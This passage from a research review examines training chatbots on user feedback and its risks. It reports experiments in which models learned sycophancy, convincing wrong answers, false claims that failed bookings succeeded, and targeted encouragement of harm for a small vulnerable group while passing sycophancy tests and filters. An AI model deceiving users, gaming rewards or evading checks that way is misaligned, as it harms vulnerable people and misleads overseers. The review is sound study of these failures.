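where $x$ is the conversation up to that answer, $o$ is the user's follow-up, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that word. Suppose the model originally gave the second word, "water", a probability of 50%, and gives it 5% when the objection is in the prompt. The signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If "YES" goes from 40% to 80%, its signal is +0.7 and it becomes more likely. The model has to learn this without the objection, because the next user won't have made it yet.

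This method can keep the good parts of an answer and discourage the bad ones, whereas a thumbs-down gives one label to the whole answer. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the signal was strongly negative on words such as "Hey" and "Just". When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of dissatisfaction and requests for changes. The conversations yielded about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows results for the two Qwen models. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions that software can check, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The middle columns cover the two parts of a newer version of Arena-Hard.

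| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard maths and coding | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| After selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| After random WildChat conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| After selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

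The gains were mostly small, and two versions of Olmo3-7B gained even less. But the training didn't cause the large losses that the NYU team saw on WildBench. It also worked without imitating the logged answers, which came from older and often weaker models. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy those answers instead, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

The method depends on how well the model responds to criticism. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a tenant that her deposit is refundable, and she answers, "No it isn't, my landlord told me." If her reply makes the model abandon its answer, training will make the correct answer less likely for the next tenant. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model, and that users could exploit this over time. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that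 contains the follow-up, and these might specify when the model should keep its original answer.

They also used the method to adapt a model to a single user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences suddenly reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, and a simulated user with a fixed list of preferences is much more consistent than a person.

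Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the wording of feedback even more directly in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*. They train a model to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment, then ask it for one that would receive a positive comment. If the comments come from users, this could again produce answers that please users without helping them.

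### What a complaint adds

If much of the gain in these studies would have come without user feedback, developers might do just as well by asking a strong model to find its own mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this view underrates feedback, because the models that judge the results miss the corrections.

The researchers took o3's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in maths and software, and had another model plant errors. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a message explaining how to fix the error. The message raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

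Vaguer feedback helped less. On a smaller sample, a full explanation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 32 percentage points, naming the problem raised it by 17, and saying only that something was wrong raised it by 10. A thumbs-down is roughly equivalent to the last of these, so a developer who reduces written complaints to thumbs-down labels may lose much of their value.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where a model fixed an error only when it was given the user's feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the answers written with and without feedback, without being told about the error. For Gemini 3 Flash's answers, it chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. For Qwen3-8B's answers, it chose the corrected one 80.9% of the time, probably because a large model can more easily spot errors that a small one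 can't fix. Gemini 3 Flash was also worse at judging errors that it couldn't fix by itself. Model judges of this kind are therefore least reliable on the errors where user feedback is most useful.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But another model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and it agreed poorly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). It also checked answers against the complaint itself, which favours answers generated with access to that complaint.

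These results give a reason to doubt the NYU team's negative findings, which were also based on GPT-4's scores, but don't overturn them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, and their finding that about half of complaints are personal is a separate reason why training on all complaints could do harm.

### Mouse and eye movements

Most people don't comment on the answers they read, but they still scroll, pause and skip. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded this behaviour in 59 paid online workers. The workers chose topics, asked chatbots about them and rated the answers, while the website logged their mouse position and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

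In 695 side-by-side comparisons of two answers, reward models that had only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that used mouse and eye movements reached 64%. People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was more useful than webcam eye tracking, especially with long answers, which people had to scroll through.

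The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

They then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers on a ten-point scale. The text-only reward model raised scores by 0.12 points, and one based on mouse movements without gaze raised them by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions more accurate. Training on the workers' stated choices raised scores by only 0.11, perhaps because those choices came without a measure of confidence.

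The workers had to read and compare two answers, which most chatbot users never do. A person who leaves an answer on the screen and walks away would seem to be reading it closely, and phone users have no mouse. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's movements without consent.

### When a model learns every night

Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this approach with simulated users and found that it can also go badly wrong.

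A very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp tested it on 50 other tasks, and it scored 13 out of 100 before the nightly training began. When the judge was the shop's own record of whether the purchase matched the request, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there.

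When the model judged its own work, the score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. Letting it also read the user's reaction didn't help. In five such year-long runs, the average peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5. Once the model had accepted a few failures as successes, it trained on them and produced more.

Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model as the judge, which read only the user's request and reaction. The second version of this judge failed when the simulated users became more polite. One shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, although the model being trained had bought nothing for them. The judge gave this its highest score. Three of five runs collapsed after training on one to three such messages on the first night.

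A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with the shop's own record. The fifth collapsed after a single mistake. By day 60 the average had fallen to the level of self-judging, even though most accepted attempts were still real successes. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few of them.

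Even correctly interpreted reactions can mislead if users don't know what happened. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures.

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The relationship was strong, but the task was narrow. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase before time ran out, and the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. If a company trains a large model on filtered data and tests it before release, the model is unlikely to collapse suddenly. The company could still accept a failed conversation as a success, for example when a customer says thanks for a refund that never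 arrives.

### The problem with model judges

These studies evaluated their trained models with benchmarks, model judges, simulated users and small groups of recruits. None released its model to the public and measured whether people came back. The choice of evaluation can change the result. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, users' feedback added 5.7 points when the judge was given the user's history, but only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval, where it wasn't.

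Their study with people doesn't show which figure is more accurate. Ten participants each compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained models to the original Llama more than 70% of the time. But they were judging replies to other people's requests, and the original Llama had none of the added training, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of feedback from the value of the rest of that training.

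A model judge may also give high scores to the same qualities as the reward model that selected the training data. If both score thorough, well-organised answers highly, the trained model will score well whether or not users want such answers. Version 12 of Meta's AI characters scored well with a reward model, but people used it less.

Tests with known correct answers avoid this problem. Learning from real users' follow-ups raised Qwen3-8B's score by 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro. The 5.3-point gain in reasoning that Jin and colleagues reported was also measured on such tests, but the simulated users in that work always knew where the mistake was.

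How often users return would be a better measure of whether they value a model, though not of whether it is honest with them. OpenAI's testers came back more often to the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. Flattery can't raise a model's score on a chemistry benchmark, which is a good reason to keep using benchmarks alongside live tests.

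## Training experiments that reproduce the harms

The GPT-4o episode can't show how much flattery the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have caused by itself. In an experiment, researchers can train a model on approval, hold everything else constant and measure what changes. The best-known experiments of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, used models much weaker than today's, and most replaced chatbot users with paid workers or other language models.

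### How far preference data favours agreement

A model can learn flattery from people's choices only if those choices favour it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

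The team also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned partly from the same data. For each of 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that corrected them. The agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time when the correction had no explanation. This figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction is a weak answer and the agreeing one was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true.

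Similarly, crowdworkers generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were judging somebody else's misconception. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, a user who held the misconception would be easier to please.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it for rejection sampling, the chosen answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating such mistakes became more common, as did praising a text because the user liked it. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, which may explain the difference. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

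Later work has narrowed the claim about preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets, this time accounting for whether the user was right. Preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy exists before any preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found it in models with only pre-training and another that couldn't reproduce the result in OpenAI's models.

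The term "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three of them separately throughout training: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A single score could hide a rise in one and a fall in another, as happened with Claude 2's reward model.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A model could also learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reading model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or from one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model's reward depended only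 on whether its program passed the two easiest tests, because people checking such programs mostly write a few simple tests.

The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 computing or engineering students to judge the answers, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for answers produced after training, but those answers were hardly more accurate than the ones produced before it.

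| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The readers were weak judges to begin with, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and finishing one in three minutes would require reading roughly 1,200 words a minute. The programmers had more time, but the trained model wrote more tangled code, so they relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed.

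*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, argues that faults in the experiment produced much of this effect. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the passage. The reading model could therefore earn more reward only by arguing better. Chandna's team restored the text, switched to a newer Llama model and made a few other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

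They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. When they shortened the text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little and still didn't reward-hack, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often have limited information too.

The judges did accept more wrong answers, but given this critique, the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has that effect. The experiment still resembles a common situation in live products, where a user asks a question that neither they nor the chatbot knows the answer to. If the user's rating is the only reward, training will favour better-sounding guesses.

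### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of training on users' approval. Carroll also criticized the previous experiment, and he and his fellow critics stress that training on users' feedback differs from training on annotators' feedback. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but it may have a lot about the user.

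Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They trained the chatbot on the labeled conversations and used the new version in the next round.

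The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers got similar but less reliable results when they instead trained the chatbot to imitate its highest-rated conversations.

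They tested four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, act as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of the booking |
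| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she may sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praises the plan and helps her avoid getting caught. Three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

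The booking setting is the most realistic of the four. The simulated user needs no unusual weakness, because almost anyone would be more pleased to hear that a booking went through than that it failed. Kongsilp's customer-service simulation had the same problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is less realistic, because its users have a good experience after doing the harmful thing and then rate the chatbot more highly.

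### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people who ask a therapy chatbot for help with gambling presumably don't want encouragement to gamble. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement while the rest rewarded good advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those in a chatbot's memory. The notes described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

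Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The mathematics of RLHF helps explain this result. Suppose a harmful answer earns $a$ more points than good advice from a vulnerable user and $b$ fewer from anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, and a share $s$ of users is vulnerable, the harmful answer pays only when

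$$s\,a > (1-s)\,b$$

If vulnerable users are 2% of raters, $a$ would have to be more than 49 times as large as $b$. But if the chatbot can tell from the notes which users are vulnerable, it can give each group the answer that group rewards, and the harmful answer earns more reward from vulnerable users whenever $a$ is positive. Their share of the population then affects only how many training examples come from them. A company with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 from a group that made up 2% of raters.

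In another version, the chatbot learned to identify vulnerable users from notes that didn't mention gullibility and differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to tell the users apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so some people who would have rewarded good advice also got harmful answers.

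These results suggest one way in which memory could make training on ratings more dangerous. OpenAI hasn't reported that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards. The first was to mix public safety data into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mixture. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

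Two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language were poor at detecting the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A company that adds a sycophancy test to its launch process, as OpenAI promised to do after April 2025, could therefore pass a model that still treats the affected users badly if the test prompts don't resemble those users' messages and memory notes.

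The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried training against the rejected conversations instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed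 hiding an error as an example of deception, but it often missed this subtler behaviour.

The researchers also asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, even advice to take drugs. This could make written reasoning less useful for detecting the problem, since a reviewer would find mostly good intentions. But the prompt repeatedly instructed the model to explain its motives, and such explanations don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer.

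### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of this work on a much stronger model. The closest later experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who chose between two messages. In one method, the models learned to imitate the winning message, and in the other they also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

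The table gives the results for the second method. The win rate is against the same model before training, and GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
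| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were about 1.5 percentage points or less. The paper's summary gives relative increases, which sound larger, such as 188.6% for Qwen's social media posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading, so approval and honesty don't always conflict.

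El and Zou also checked one result with people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated audience did. This suggests that a simulated audience can predict people's choices in a simple task. It doesn't show that people were choosing deception, because GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of those pitches, too few to explain the whole preference.

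*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models on a style users often like, without using users' approval as a training signal. Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. Meta's chatbots became more cheerful when trained on hearts from users. If cheerfulness also reduces accuracy, rewarding hearts could make a model less accurate even if no user had rewarded a wrong answer. This is another reason to measure accuracy separately.

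### Dishonest ratings

Malicious users can also corrupt a shared model through their ratings, as *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates.

Developers of today's chatbots have published little about how they defend against this. The most detailed account is still Meta's work on detecting trolls for BlenderBot. OpenAI capped the number of prompts it used from each customer for InstructGPT, which would also have reduced any one person's influence, but the cap didn't apply to ratings.

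Academic researchers have tried to calculate the most damage an attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) does this for attackers who adapt while a model is learning, and tests the method on a public dataset of helpfulness ratings. The reward model in that test was a weighted sum of features from an older language model, so the calculated limit doesn't carry over to the more complex reward models that companies use.

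### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so its high reward was expected. It is more informative that a safety-trained model learned this behaviour within a few rounds, singled out a small group of users for it and still passed standard tests. Whether this would happen in a product depends partly on how many real users rate answers the same way.

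*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation that also uses simulated users, warns that simulated users may not capture real people's changing emotions, irrationality or resistance. A real person might enjoy being encouraged to gamble and be furious about it a few days later. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users give exploitable ratings. This is reasonable, but those users must also rate often enough for training to learn from them, and the chatbot must have some way of recognising them.

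The simulated feedback was also much cleaner than real feedback. Every conversation got a score, and one in eight received a label. On real products, explicit ratings are much rarer, and some are careless or accidental. This noise would slow the learning of both harmful and useful behaviour, but a service with enough users could average much of it out.

The main experiments also rewarded only the simulated user's satisfaction, whereas companies combine several rewards. Mixing in safety data differs from using a separate safety reward to score every new answer. Such a reward might have penalised the therapy chatbot's encouragement directly, though it could have missed the subtle discouragement in the booking setting, as the filter did.

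Other differences between these experiments and deployed chatbots could make the harm worse in practice. A stronger model may be better at working out who is vulnerable, and better training methods could reward influence over a whole conversation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but it was too unstable to increase the harm significantly. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves or others happened on platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. But nobody has shown that the training caused those cases, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people to begin with.

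Meta's heart experiment is the closest to a real product, because it combined real users' reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Safety violations rose by only about one percentage point, but an average could hide serious harm to a small group. If 2% of users began getting harmful advice in half their conversations, the overall rate would also rise by only one point. Han and colleagues didn't report results for vulnerable users separately.

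## Whether people prefer answers that serve them badly

Williams and colleagues' experiments used simulated users, who might judge answers less wisely than real people do. Several teams have now run tests with thousands of human participants, and Anthropic has studied thumbs ratings on half a million real interactions. People tend to rate an answer more highly when it takes their side, even when it is probably bad for them or for somebody else. The evidence that such answers leave people worse off in the long run is weaker.

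### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 language models with human judgements. Four were commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models.

The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions (such as forging a former supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Another language model then checked whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

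On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the forum disputes and 47% of the harmful cases. In requests for ordinary advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". Cheng and colleagues report that overall, models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. That matches the simple average of 48, 51 and 47, so the 48% and 49% are probably gaps in percentage points. The models would then have endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests. If 48% were a relative increase, they would have endorsed only about 58%.

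For advice and harmful actions, the rates also exclude answers that took no explicit side. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so if it endorsed 47% of those, it endorsed about a tenth of the full set. That is still a lot of encouragement for forgery and lying, but much less than a reader would assume from the 47% figure alone.

### Three experiments about conflicts

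Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o's answer had supported the writer. They then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others talked to one that disapproved.

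The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales. All of the differences are statistically significant.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
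| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

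Giving the chatbot a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm one did not reduce its effect on people's judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

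Training a chatbot on these participants' ratings would teach it to affirm people, and the ratings would include no feedback from the person who is owed an apology.

It is less clear how much harm the affirmation did. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because in testing people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in willingness to apologise could therefore exist partly because disapproval made people more contrite. No one independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the affirming chatbot would have been right to say so. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, and people who intend to apologise don't always do it.

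### Affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots

A team including Cheng and Lee later added a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants.

In one of them, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. They rated it only 0.07 higher for practical advice and new perspectives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user valued the comfort or the information, so a reward model trained on it would still score the sycophantic answer higher.

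In the longest study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks about subjects such as relationships, careers and habits. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group moved 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people.

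These differences are small, a fifth of a point on a questionnaire, and the researchers had labelled social satisfaction an exploratory measure in advance. But three weeks is a short time, and a company would hope for the opposite result from a chatbot that users find more helpful and more understanding.

A further experiment with 1,099 people complicates the findings of Cheng and colleagues. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider their perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the two papers don't contradict each other, but the result gives some support to the idea that disapproval accounted for part of the earlier gap. That matters for judging the harm, but less for predicting what training would do, because participants in both teams' experiments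 rated the affirming chatbot more highly.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two chatbots, but a company that picked a single default by popular vote would pick the sycophantic one.

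### What Claude's users rated highly

These experiments used recruited participants and chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter or disagree. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in Claude 2. The new study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and searched for signs of "disempowerment potential", which has three forms:

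- Reality distortion: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is following them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending romantic messages that Claude wrote word for word.

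The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for analysing conversations without people reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on each form of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, and wrote a short description of what happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anybody. The researchers worked from the ratings and summaries.

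About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for reality distortion. Severe potential for each of the other two forms of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In about one in 300 conversations, the user was in a severely vulnerable state. Software development made up around 40% of use and showed very little distortion potential or severe vulnerability. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion.

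The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what a person did next. The researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their own values in 0.018%. In some of these last cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Many people with regrets would never return to report them, so the true rates could be higher.

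The true rates could also be lower, because a few mistakes matter a great deal when something is this rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In a check against human labels, over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human's, but that measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

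The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for all three forms and consistent across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect people rating more generously when they talk about relationships than when they debug code.

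In conversations with signs of actual harm, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those whose judgements or actions had been distorted gave far fewer. Some of this difference comes from the method. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" seldom press thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Even so, the difference shows why ratings would be a poor way to detect harm, since people who don't realise they have been misled have no reason to complain.

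A thumbs-up can also reflect real help. Suppose a woman has been trying for weeks to tell her mother that she isn't coming home for Christmas, and Claude writes a message that she sends unchanged. The classifier might well mark this as action distortion potential, and she might be right to be grateful. The study has no way to distinguish her from someone who will regret the message, and it doesn't show how either would have rated a reply that asked what they wanted to say. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues include that comparison, so the two kinds of evidence are stronger together.

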